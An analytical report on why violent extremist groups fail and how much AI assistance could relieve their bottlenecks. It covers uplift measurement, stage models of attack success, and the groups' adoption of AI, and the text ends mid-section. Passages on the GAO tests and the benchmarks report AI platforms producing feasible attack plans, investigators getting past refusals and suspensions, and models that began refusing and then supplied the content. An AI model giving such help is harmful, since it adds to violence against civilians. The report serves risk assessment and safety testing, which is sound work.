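# Which bottlenecks of violent extremist organizations AI assistance could relieve

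## Why most violent extremist organizations fail

A violent extremist organization is a non-state group that uses violence against civilians or the state for ideological ends. The term covers both secret cells of half a dozen people and insurgent armies that govern towns and collect taxes. Researchers have recorded many hundreds of these groups going back to the late 1960s. Most of those that ended did so without achieving their goals.

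The reasons violent extremist organizations fail affect how much AI systems could help them. Researchers call the difference AI makes to what someone can do "uplift". Its size depends on the group's bottleneck, which is the constraint that currently limits what the group can do. Easing other constraints changes little. For example, a group with plenty of willing members but no money would gain little from a better recruitment video.

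### Cells, insurgencies and online movements

Most groups are small. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a study for the research institute RAND, covers 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, nearly two-thirds of which had fewer than 100 members. A group of that size is usually one secret cell or a few cells. Its members live in areas the state polices, so they have to hide, and a few arrests can end the group. The United Freedom Front, which claimed roughly ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, had seven known members, and the authorities had arrested all of them by the end of 1985.

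An insurgency fights to overthrow a government or to break away from it. Jones and Libicki use the word only for wars that have killed more than 1,000 people, including more than 100 on each side. Unlike a cell, insurgents who hold territory can train recruits and discipline members fairly openly, but they have to fight an army. *Does Warfare Matter?*, by Balcells and Kalyvas, found that irregular (guerrilla) wars last significantly longer than other civil wars and tend to end in government victory. Rebels win more often in conventional wars.

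A loose online movement has almost no organization. Its followers share a doctrine, symbols and forums, and occasionally one of them attacks without orders. The police have no chain of command to break, but the movement also has nobody to train the attacker or negotiate on its behalf. Jones and Libicki counted only groups with at least some command and control, so their figures on how groups end do not cover these movements.

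Real groups straddle the types. An insurgency at home may run secret cells abroad and have admirers online who have never met a member.

### How long groups last

For years, the standard view was that hardly any extremist group lasts. Before anyone had built a global dataset, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote in a 1992 encyclopedia article that "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year." Dozens of later studies repeated the figure, some more strongly than Rapoport had. In *Only the Bad Die Young*, a 2016 study of far-right groups, Suttmoeller, Chermak and Freilich still began from the premise that extremist groups usually form and die within a year.

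Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked the 90 percent figure against the eight largest global datasets. The share of groups that lasted a year or less ranged from 25 to 74 percent across the datasets and averaged 52 percent.

Most of this wide spread seems to come from how researchers define a group. The three lowest figures come from datasets of about 600 groups each, which draw on RAND's records. The three highest come from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks from which researchers extracted more than 2,000 group names. The small datasets probably miss short-lived groups, while the large ones may count aliases or cells of a bigger organization as separate groups. The Global Terrorism Database also lists drug cartels. When Phillips left out the three small datasets, the average rose to 68 percent. Somewhere between half and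 two-thirds is a fair reading, but it is a rough estimate.

In 2004, Rapoport narrowed the claim to left-wing groups. In the four datasets that record ideology, left-wing groups fail in their first year more often than religious or ethnic ones, but the rate is far below 90 percent. In three of four datasets that Phillips examined, more than half of the groups that survived their first year ended before their tenth.

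### How groups end

Of the 648 groups in the RAND study, 244 were still active in 2006 and 136 had splintered, meaning their members continued terrorism in other groups. Jones and Libicki sorted the other 268 by the main reason why they ended.

| Main cause | Groups | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% |

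"Politics" means members gave up violence, either under a peace settlement or because peaceful methods looked more promising. This outcome is not always a failure. RENAMO, a Mozambican insurgent group, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in parliament two years later. "Policing" means police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members.

If anything, the 10 percent figure for victory is too high. It excludes groups that splintered, and when they are counted, under 7 percent of the 404 groups that ended achieved victory. Jones and Libicki also judged that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the victories. For instance, several groups that wanted an independent Armenia disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had played no part in its collapse.

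Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Groups involved in an insurgency negotiated a settlement in nearly half of cases and won in a quarter. The study gives two figures, 19 and 25 percent, for how often they were defeated by military force. *What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* (Phillips 2016) reviewed ten quantitative studies and found that larger size was repeatedly associated with longer survival. Some of this may be reverse causation, as Jones and Libicki acknowledge, because a group that lasts longer has more time to recruit.

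Assigning one main cause to each group takes judgment because the causes overlap. In the 1980s Italy offered members of armed groups shorter sentences in exchange for information, and 389 had accepted by 1989. This could be classified as either politics or policing. The dataset also probably misses many purely domestic groups from earlier decades, because RAND's records covered only international incidents until 1998.

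The data end in 2006, and no religious group had achieved victory by then. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the Syrian government in 2024. Both were large insurgencies, so their victories fit the finding about size, but they are exceptions to the one about religion.

### What groups run short of

Coordination is hard for any group that has to hide, because agreeing on plans, passing on instructions and accounting for spending all leave evidence that the police can find. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro built a theory of secret organizations around this trade-off between security and efficiency.

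Violent extremist organizations need money for safe houses, travel, equipment and members' living costs. Much of it comes from outside, which leaves a group vulnerable when a backer loses interest or disappears. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the FMLN, a left-wing insurgency in El Salvador, lost its foreign assistance, and in January 1992 it made peace with the government.

Infiltration means placing or recruiting informants and undercover officers inside a group. In Quebec, police surveillance and informants led to a series of arrests and convictions between 1970 and 1972, and the separatist Liberation Front of Quebec's violence ended in the same period. Jones and Libicki found that policing was quite effective against groups of under 1,000 members and almost never effective against larger ones, so infiltration is mainly a problem for small groups.

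Skill is scarce because some of the work, especially with weapons, depends on tacit knowledge. People gain this knowledge through practice and from each other, and written instructions do not fully convey it. Arrests remove the people who have it. The Black Liberation Army, an American group founded in 1971, ambushed police officers about 20 times. By 1974 the authorities had jailed 18 members, and investigators linked those still free to only a few further incidents. It is impossible to tell from the outcome whether the survivors lacked skill, numbers or the will to go on, and the same is true of most groups that fade away.

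A group needs recruits to replace members it loses to prison, death or exhaustion, and without them it lasts only as long as its founders do. Jones and Libicki cite Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of how terrorist campaigns end, as saying that the left-wing groups of the 1970s never stated their goals clearly enough for a second generation to adopt them. But recruiting also makes a group easier to infiltrate, since any newcomer may be an informant.

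### When the strategy is the problem

Some groups have people, money and weapons and fail anyway. Their attacks can alienate the community they depend on for shelter and sympathy, which researchers call backlash. Other groups want something no government could grant. In the RAND data, no group that sought a social revolution or an empire spanning several states won.

Al-Qaeda shows that an organization can carry out many attacks and still be far from achieving its aims. Jones and Libicki wrote in 2008 that it had been involved in more attacks since September 2001 than in all the years before. They also put its chance of overthrowing any government close to zero, partly because it had made enemies of nearly every government. It had too few allies and no achievable goal, and better planning or equipment would not have fixed either problem.

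Groups that fail politically can still harm people, however. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, came nowhere near creating the utopian society it wanted. AI assistance could increase a group's operational capacity, meaning its ability to plan, prepare and carry out violence, without bringing it closer to its political aims.

### Does terrorism achieve its aims?

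In the early 2000s, several prominent scholars argued that terrorism works. Robert Pape, the best known of them, examined eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and linked six to significant policy changes by the target state. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape had counted limited gains, such as partial Israeli withdrawals, as victories.

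Abrahms took the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, identified 42 policy aims from standard descriptions of the groups, and compared those aims with what happened. The groups had achieved three, or 7 percent. Hezbollah achieved two of these, the departure of multinational peacekeepers from Lebanon in 1984 and of Israeli forces in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of parts of Sri Lanka, which ended by the time the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. The scoring favored the groups, because Abrahms counted partial successes as successes and attributed every success to the violence.

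All three successes were among the eight territorial aims. Groups that wanted to transform or destroy the target society failed in all 22 cases. Abrahms put more weight on whom the groups attacked than on what they wanted. Those that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their aims, including the territorial ones. The proposed explanation, from social psychology, is that people infer someone's aims from the effects of their actions. A public that sees its civilians killed concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, whatever their actual demands, and its government sees no point in bargaining.

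Jones and Libicki agree that terrorism seldom works but think the breadth of a group's goals explains this better than its choice of targets. Three successes are too few to settle which explanation is better. The sample also includes only groups that were still active after 2001, so it leaves out any that had won and disbanded earlier. This excludes some of the standard counterexamples, such as the National Liberation Front in Algeria. Still, the basic finding has held up in at least one later comparison. According to the review *The effectiveness of terrorism*, in 2012 Abrahms compared guerrilla campaigns with campaigns against civilians and again found that governments were far less likely to make concessions when civilians were the target.

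Another objection is that Abrahms defined success too strictly. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) treats a seat at the negotiating table as itself a gain. It uses monthly data on 106 rebel groups in African civil wars between 1989 and 2010, 45 of which had used terrorism. In its statistical model, a group with no successful terrorist attacks in a given month had about a 30 percent chance of negotiations in the next, and after ten attacks the chance nearly doubled. Concessions also became more frequent. Thomas argues that such attacks show the population that the government cannot protect it, which weakens the government's hold on the country. The model controls only roughly for rebel strength. The average was 0.36 attacks a month, so the estimates for ten or more rest on unusual months.

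Terrorism looks less effective in comparisons of how wars end. Slate (2015) reported research by the political scientist Page Fortna in which rebels who did not use terrorism won about 20 percent of the time, far more often than those who did. Rebels who used terrorism also reached negotiated outcomes much less often. These findings don't necessarily contradict Thomas, who followed groups from month to month, whereas Fortna compared how their wars ended. Terrorism might bring a government into negotiations during a war and still leave the rebels worse off when it ends.

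Other critics doubt that terrorism should be judged by whether it wins political demands. Krause, in *The political effectiveness of non-state violence*, argues that armed groups pursue a shared cause, such as a new state, while competing with rivals in the same movement for dominance. An attack can therefore help the group even if it doesn't advance the cause. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), likewise describe attacks meant to outdo a rival group or wreck a peace deal, and Polo and González, in *The Power to Resist*, treat terrorism in civil wars as a way to mobilize support. Abrahms replied to Krause in the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, saying that Krause had misdescribed the research and repeating that terrorists "almost never attain their political demands". Both views can be right, because Abrahms had from the start excluded intermediate gains, such as attention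 and support, from his measure of success, and he accepted that terrorism often brings them.

Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, make a theoretical argument that distinguishes a group from the people who fund and shelter it. Supporters' contributions let the group attack more. To end those contributions, the target government may move its policy toward what the supporters want. The group is then easier to defeat because its supporters have stopped contributing.

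## How help from AI is measured

AI might ease some of the shortages that hold back violent extremist organizations, but a dangerous answer from a chatbot does not by itself show how much it helps. The person who asked might have found the same material elsewhere in an afternoon, or might have been unable to use it. Uplift is the difference between what someone achieves with AI and what the same person would have achieved without it, and nobody can observe both outside an experiment.

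### Compared with what?

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, measures uplift against ordinary public sources such as a web search. An answer gives uplift if it helps someone do something they couldn't do before, or do it faster or more reliably, so an answer can give uplift even when every fact in it was already public. A confident but wrong answer gives no uplift, and someone who acts on it may end up worse off.

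A search engine is only one possible baseline. People also learn from printed manuals, and a member of an established group may know somebody who has done the work before. Uplift is smaller when these alternatives are better. The same correct answer from a chatbot could save a month of evenings for someone working alone, but add almost nothing for someone whose experienced associate would have explained it in an hour and then pointed out any mistakes. A figure for uplift therefore holds only for a particular kind of user. One measured on isolated beginners would probably overstate what AI gives a group with its own experts, at least in the areas those experts cover.

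The baseline is also changing. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, points out that many people now use a chatbot where they once used a search engine. As that habit spreads, it gets harder to say what "without AI" means for an ordinary person.

*Guardrails Under Test* offers two replies to skeptics, who often object that anyone sufficiently motivated could have found the information online anyway. The first is that a model not only retrieves information but also gathers scattered material, adds to it and coaches the user privately for as long as the user likes. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's answers with search results. The second is that help accumulates. Over a long exchange, a model might correct misunderstandings, settle doubts and give a wavering person the sense that someone takes the project seriously. This is plausible, especially for people who radicalize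 alone, but a test that grades answers one at a time would miss it.

### From uplift to expected harm

A large uplift on one task may barely change the amount of violence. A simple formula connects them:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

"Expected" means the average over many attempts, and "success" means that the attackers carry out the attack, whether or not they achieve their political goals. Abrahms found that attackers rarely achieve those goals.

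Propaganda mainly affects the number of attempts, because it changes how many people want to attack. Operational help, meaning help with planning and preparation, mainly affects the chance of success and the harm each success does. Expected harm is the product of these three terms, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Whether propaganda or operational help is the greater danger therefore depends on how far AI can change each term.

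The terms are not fully independent. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and 3.6 percent succeed, for an average of 3.6 successes. If propaganda doubles the attempts and the newcomers are as capable as everyone else, the average rises to 7.2. If the newcomers succeed only half as often, it rises to 5.4. Operational help can also increase the number of attempts, since some people who would have given up may decide that they can carry out an attack.

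The chance of success is itself a product whenever an attempt has to get through several stages. Take an invented example with five stages. An attempt that reaches a given stage passes it with a chance of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.2, in that order. The chance of passing all five is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.036

or about one in 28. Now suppose an AI system makes the first stage certain. The overall chance rises to 0.040, a gain of 11 percent. If the system instead doubles the chance at the last stage, from 0.2 to 0.4, the overall chance doubles to 0.072.

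Help with any one stage can multiply the total chance of success by at most one divided by that stage's present chance. This limit is 1.11 for the first stage and 5 for the last. Making the last stage certain would raise the total to 0.18, almost as much as the 0.2 that would come from making all the other four certain. A model's excellent performance on a task most people can already manage is therefore weak evidence of potential harm.

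Modest help at every stage can add up to a large effect. If an assistant raised the chance of success at each stage by a tenth, the overall chance would rise by 61 percent, to 0.058, though no single improvement would look alarming. This is probably the best argument for worrying about general-purpose assistants as well as about answers to a few especially dangerous questions.

All these figures assume that help at one stage doesn't change the chances of passing later stages, which is doubtful. People who pass an early stage only because of AI may be less able than those who would have passed it anyway, and may fail more often later. If so, 0.040 overestimates the effect of perfecting the first stage.

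### When the scarcest input sets the limit

In the five-stage example, an improvement at any stage helps at least a little. In a stricter model, which economists call a Leontief production function, output depends only on the scarcest input. Suppose a group has enough money for eight attacks a year, enough willing members for six and enough expertise for one. Expertise is the bottleneck, so the group can carry out only one attack, and more money or members would not change that. If its expertise grew tenfold, it could carry out only six, because recruitment would become the new bottleneck.

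The two models can use the same five numbers. In the scarcest-input model, each number is the group's level of supply of one input, where 1 means that the group has as much of that input as it could use.

| Change | Product of the stages | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| First number raised from 0.9 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Every number raised by a tenth | 0.058 | 0.22 |
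| Last number doubled to 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.40 |
| All but the last raised to 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

The columns measure different things, so only changes within a column are comparable. In both models, help is most valuable at the weakest point. Their results differ for all other help, most sharply in the bottom row, where perfect help with everything except the weakest point raises the product more than fivefold but does not help a group that depends on its scarcest input.

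The product model seems to better describe a single plot that must succeed at a series of steps. The scarcest-input model fits an organization that needs several things at once and cannot replace one with another. Real groups presumably fall somewhere in between, because some inputs can partly replace others. A rich group, for example, can sometimes pay for skills that its members lack. The choice of model matters for policy because, if the scarcest input sets the limit, AI systems could be very useful to a group in many ways without making it more dangerous, until they eased the shortage of that input.

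### What tests of models can show

A model's output depends on its knowledge and on its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that AI companies use to try to prevent misuse. Testers send requests to a model and examine its responses. Unlike researchers who rely on court records or interviews, they can do this before anyone has misused the model and repeat it on the next version.

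*Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most used AI platforms. In spring 2026, GAO staff obtained attack plans from all four and judged them feasible after doing research and surveillance and interviewing experts. The information was not new, but the platforms saved time. Each produced a plan in less than 12 hours, which GAO contrasts with weeks or months. The platforms' safeguards responded in every case, for instance with refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got past them.

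ABC News reports in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) that the investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios and ran the test once on each. Four single runs can show that something is possible, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it happens. A method that worked only half the time would still succeed in all four runs one time in sixteen. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results don't support a ranking either. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, so the findings describe the platforms as they were in the spring.

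The time saved is the part of GAO's result closest to a measure of uplift. GAO does not describe a second team that did the same work without AI, so "weeks or months" is best read as a judgment about how long the work would usually take. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its own staff were professional investigators, and a beginner might have taken longer or accepted a worse plan without noticing. Still, a reduction from weeks to hours is so large that the time saved would be substantial even if the estimate were somewhat wrong.

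The harm done by saving time depends on whether time was the constraint. Faster planning changes little for an organization that has been waiting a year for a skilled member. It could matter more for an impulsive individual, who might otherwise lose interest over several weeks of reading, or whose family might notice the change during those weeks.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tried to measure how often models help. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of the group's first benchmark, a standard set of requests for comparing models. In the version published in July 2026, the testers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases, and in another 15 percent they began with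 a refusal but then supplied the content.

Unlike GAO, *Guardrails Under Test* used an explicit baseline. Software ran the equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could retrieve in a comparable time, and the testers graded what the models' responses added. Compared with a refusal rate alone, this better answers the objection that everything is already online. Of the 43 percent of responses that were not full refusals, about a quarter added nothing useful to a search, so counting refusals alone would have overstated how much the models helped. But the baseline simulates a competent searcher, so it cannot represent a clumsy one, who would gain more from a model, or a group with an expert, which would gain less. The same organization also chose the prompts, built the baseline and graded the answers, and another team might define "usable" differently.

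The one-third figure is an average over responses, not the chance that a would-be attacker gets help. Of the 27 models, four were closed and 23 were open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them outside the developer's supervision. Two of the open-weight models were versions without safeguards, which the testers included as a worst case. The average describes how models behave across the market rather than what a typical user encounters, because a few closed products have a large share of the users.

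Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. Its testers asked each question once, in English, without following up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse they had listed. The description is fair for a persistent user of a given model, who could presumably get more from it than the testers did with one question. It is less clearly right for the untested kinds of misuse, where models might help more or less often. The results also don't establish a minimum level of harm, because they measure only what models will supply.

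A larger round followed in October 2026. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the testers put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five models failed. The July figure is a share of responses and the October figure is a share of models, so the difference does not mean that models had become twice as helpful to terrorists since July. A model could fail by giving a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or by scoring below 90 out of 100 overall. Such a strict rule makes sense for a safety standard, since one bad answer may be all that somebody needs, but it produces a much higher number.

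Although the models tested in the October round were available to extremist organizations, the testers found no evidence that these organizations were using them, apart from one extremist chatbot (Kitson, 2026, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*). Groups may use such models without anyone finding out, particularly models that run on their own computers.

Neither GAO nor Tech Against Terrorism showed that an attack would succeed. Both tests examined information, and nobody tried to act on it. Someone who did would still have to obtain what the plan called for, do the practical work and avoid arrest. The practical work often depends on tacit knowledge, which no written plan fully supplies. GAO's investigators could also ask experts whether a plan was sound, which someone plotting in secret usually can't do. In the five-stage example, a test might show that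 AI raises one stage from 0.8 to 1. The overall chance of success would then rise from 0.036 to 0.045 if the other stages stayed the same, which neither test examined.

The tests also don't show that the later stages would stop an attacker, and an attack can kill people even if it achieves much less than planned. GAO described the output only as information that "could assist a malicious actor", which is about the most this kind of evidence can support.

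### What court records can show

Court records concern people who meant to attack. When investigators recover a defendant's conversations with a chatbot, prosecutors can show what the defendant asked, what the model answered and what the defendant did next, a sequence that no test of a model can supply.

However, the cases include only conduct that led to a charge, so they probably overrepresent plotters who were careless or unlucky. If AI helped some people avoid detection, their cases would be missing. Attackers who die are often never tried, although investigators may still publish what they found. The cases also appear months or years after the conduct, as *Guardrails Under Test* notes.

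The other difficulty is that a record can show that a defendant consulted an AI system before an attack without showing whether a search engine would have done as well. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The list establishes that people planning violence use AI, but not how many of those deaths AI caused. Some of the cases are mass violence with no clear ideology, which makes the list even less informative about organizations.

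Wells concluded in September 2025 that none of the cases then public appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. The conclusion rested on only three prominent examples of offline violence, at least two of which might not count as terrorism. In one of them, the evidence was the arrested man's claim that he had "used AI". Wells was also writing about older systems, before the GAO tests and the benchmark. The finding is a reasonable summary of the record at that date, but it is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

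The number of cases involving AI could also rise without AI making plotters more capable. Wells expects AI to turn up more often in investigations simply because more people use it every day. Suppose 10 percent of the public use chatbots for research in one year and 40 percent do a few years later. If plotters use them at the same rate as everyone else, the share of plots involving a chatbot will quadruple, even if chatbots give no uplift. Better evidence would be plotters succeeding at tasks that similar people used to fail at, but showing this requires details about earlier failures that court records may not contain.

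AI companies add to this record by disclosing misuse on their own platforms. ABC News mentions one such disclosure, from September 2026, about users in Yemen who tried to use a model for weapons work and did not succeed. A company can examine attempts that never reach a court, including failures. But it chooses what to publish, usually cannot see what users do after they leave the platform, and cannot see how people use open-weight models they run themselves.

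### What interviews can show

Interviews can reach members of organizations that no court is likely to try, such as Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist insurgency whose use of AI is the subject of *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). They are the best way to learn how a group did a task before it had AI, why it adopted a tool, and whether it later stopped using that tool. A chatbot transcript would leave most of this out. An interviewer can also ask which shortage was holding the group back, and the answer would help in choosing between the two models of output.

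Interview answers are hard to check. A member may exaggerate the group's sophistication, and a defector may say what seems likely to earn better treatment. People also tend to credit a new tool with improvements that had other causes, such as the arrival of an experienced recruit around the same time. Researchers can only interview the people they can find, who may differ from the rest of the group. When several people independently describe a practice, their interviews are strong evidence that it exists, but much weaker evidence of how much difference it made.

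### What controlled trials can show

A controlled trial is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI, usually giving both groups internet access, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the AI. Trials of novices doing laboratory tasks use this design.

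A small trial that finds no significant effect may have missed a large one. Suppose that 10 percent of people complete a task without AI and 20 percent complete it with AI. With 20 people in each group, researchers would expect two successes without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this doubling at the usual threshold for statistical significance, they would need about 200 people per group.

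Trials also have to use safe substitute tasks, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to prepare an attack. The volunteers are not hiding from the police, can stop whenever they like, and face no consequences if they fail. Fear and secrecy make real work harder, so success rates in a laboratory are probably higher than real ones, both for the group with AI and for the group without it. The difference between the groups might be larger or smaller in practice. A committed extremist may also persist for months, while a volunteer has a few days or weeks.

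Finally, a trial of one task measures uplift at only one stage. In the invented example, if AI raised the chance of success at one of the middle stages from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall chance would rise from 0.036 to 0.043. That calculation requires the chances at the other four stages, which for real groups are mostly guesses.

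## How militant groups take up new tools, and the case of Boko Haram

Even an AI tool that performs well in trials can't relieve a militant group's bottlenecks until the group finds out that it exists, gets access to it, teaches members to use it and decides whom to trust with it. Trials leave out these steps because researchers give volunteers the tool and a task.

### Communications first, weapons later

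Militant groups have usually been quick to adopt new ways of reaching an audience but slow to adopt new ways of attacking. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, trace this pattern from newspapers in the 19th century through television in the 20th to social media in the 21st. They find it unsurprising, because terrorism is a form of communication. The Islamic State, for instance, joined Twitter early and used social media to its advantage, according to a specialist quoted by Fortune (2025).

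For attacks, groups mostly use whatever is available, cheap and easy. The consequences of failure are probably part of the reason. A weapon that doesn't work may injure its maker, use up months of preparation and alert the police, while a video that nobody watches wastes only an afternoon. A secret group also has few chances to test a weapon first. "Trial and error can kill you," a former Boko Haram fighter told the researcher Antonia Juelich, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). And since familiar methods already kill people, a new one has to be much better to be worth the risk.

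There are exceptions. The Islamic State used modified drones against Iraqi and US forces in 2017, according to the news article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). More recently, jihadists in West Africa have adapted recreational drones for combat. In both cases, the groups started with a cheap consumer product that already worked. Groups seem to be more wary of unproven technology than of new technology in general, and a chatbot that much of the public already uses is more like a recreational drone than a laboratory weapon.

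Militant groups may also adopt a tool without benefiting from it. In a Hudson Institute study of how the Islamic State innovates, Broekaert and Clarke treat innovation as a change in how an organization functions, which need not make it more violent or more efficient. A group may adopt AI because its leaders are excited about it, as some companies do, and benefit little from it.

### Capability, availability and effect

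Glazzard and colleagues base their argument on the concept of an affordance, which the psychologist James Gibson introduced to describe what an environment allows an animal or person to do. A tree can offer food, an escape from predators or a view of the landscape. What a technology affords likewise depends on its users as well as its features, and can include uses its designers didn't intend. Some affordances are hidden, meaning users don't easily notice them. Others are false, meaning the tool only seems to offer them. A chatbot's confident but wrong instructions would be an example.

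The article merges two existing lists to work out which affordances matter to terrorists. In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman named nine traits that make an attack method attractive. The historian Audrey Kurth Cronin later named ten traits of the technologies most useful to violent non-state groups. Glazzard and colleagues sort the 19 traits into three categories and acknowledge that nobody has validated either list against data.

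| Category | Clarke and Newman's traits | Cronin's traits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the technology can do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customizable |
| Availability: how easily a group can use it | Obtainable, undetectable, uncomplicated, safe | Commercially available, accessible, cheap, simple to use |
| Effect: what it achieves | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

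The article then judges generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, on each of the three.

On capability, it accepts that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient. But terrorists have been able to do such research from their laptops for years, so AI mainly helps them use existing information faster. The evidence on this point is thin. Of the 28 studies included in a systematic review of work on AI and terrorism, only one addressed how terrorists might benefit from easier access to information, and only in passing. Glazzard and colleagues find many scenarios for new methods of attack but little research showing a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a new weapon. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons would still require a great deal of skill.

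AI does best on availability. Many models are free or cheap, they are easy to use, and users often believe they are safe. But internet access is limited in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. In 2025 it reached 13 percent of the population in Chad and under 20 percent in Mozambique.

Glazzard and colleagues are most doubtful that AI would make propaganda more effective. More propaganda does not necessarily win more attention or recruits, and a group that uses AI could lose respect. Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace, who study AI and extremism, call this a "legitimacy hazard". Glazzard and colleagues expect it to be especially serious for jihadists, who prize canonical religious sources and are unlikely to accept an algorithm as a voice of the divine. Groups may also have little use for the technology. A note in the article cites an unpublished 2026 working paper by Thomas Hegghammer,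 a scholar of jihadism, who observes that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI and attributes this to a lack of operational need.

The article concludes that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but that there is only limited evidence that it significantly increases operational capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, similarly expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The report also repeats the article's complaint about speculative scenarios, so it is not an entirely independent opinion. Broekaert and Clarke think AI only moderately raises the severity of the more likely scenarios, including operational planning, but they warn that small efficiencies can compound.

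That warning points to a weakness in the argument, which treats efficiency and capability as fairly separate. Small gains at every stage of an attempt can multiply into a large one, as in the invented five-stage example. If planning is a group's bottleneck, planning twice as fast also means more attacks, even though none is of a new kind.

### Two alarms that proved wrong

Skeptics also cite history. In the early 2000s many officials feared that groups such as al-Qaeda would obtain weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda had put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research and had developed potentially viable chemical devices, but it has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. The next worry was cyberterrorism, and in 2009 President Obama warned of attacks launched from "a few key strokes on the computer". Glazzard and colleagues found no destructive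 cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organization.

Meanwhile, actual attackers turned to knives and vehicles. The new technology that mattered most to them was livestreaming, which let them broadcast their attacks but didn't make the attacks deadlier. Researchers who paid attention to livestreaming early were right to do so.

Exaggerating the threat of AI-enabled terrorism diverts money and official attention from other counterterrorism work, and from AI misuse by hostile states and organized criminals, which the article describes as potentially far more likely and more damaging. It can also start what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade," in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and eventually public concern pushes governments into bad decisions. The article's example is the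 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the justification for the war, though not the only reason for it, and a more sober view of what terrorists could do might have encouraged caution.

This record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a weaker reason to predict that AI will also fall short of the fears about it. Government precautions may have prevented some of the feared attacks, and the historical record can't show how many. Chemical terrorism was also a real threat, as Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent attack in Tokyo had shown. More importantly, both alarms concerned rare and difficult weapons, so they have little bearing on whether AI helps an armed group with its ordinary work.

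### The Islamic State and al-Qaeda

Some groups are keener on AI than others. Baele and Brace argue that movements judge a technology by their own norms and values as well as its practical drawbacks, so two groups with the same access may treat it differently. Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, compared the two organizations' propaganda, guides and strategic writings and concluded that both are adopting the technology but think about it differently.

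The Islamic State's Afghan branch has printed AI user guides in its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*. According to Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026), the guides present chatbots as secure tools for propaganda, and one issue compares AI to fire, which can light a home or burn it down. The editors evidently think followers can use AI in an acceptable way, which suggests that the legitimacy hazard is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. But the guides show only what leaders want their followers to do. Glazzard and colleagues knew of the magazine's advice and still judged terrorist use of AI for propaganda and recruitment to be limited in scale.

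The two organizations' earlier experience with technology may have shaped these attitudes. Al-Qaeda's investment in unconventional weapons produced little it could use, while the Islamic State used social media and small drones successfully. This explanation is only a guess, and affiliates of either organization may behave differently from its central leadership.

### Boko Haram's trainers and AI units

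Until mid-2026, the evidence on African groups mostly fitted the skeptical view. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described their use of AI as "emerging, with little sophistication". It cited a report that one faction of Boko Haram was using AI to edit videos and written messages.

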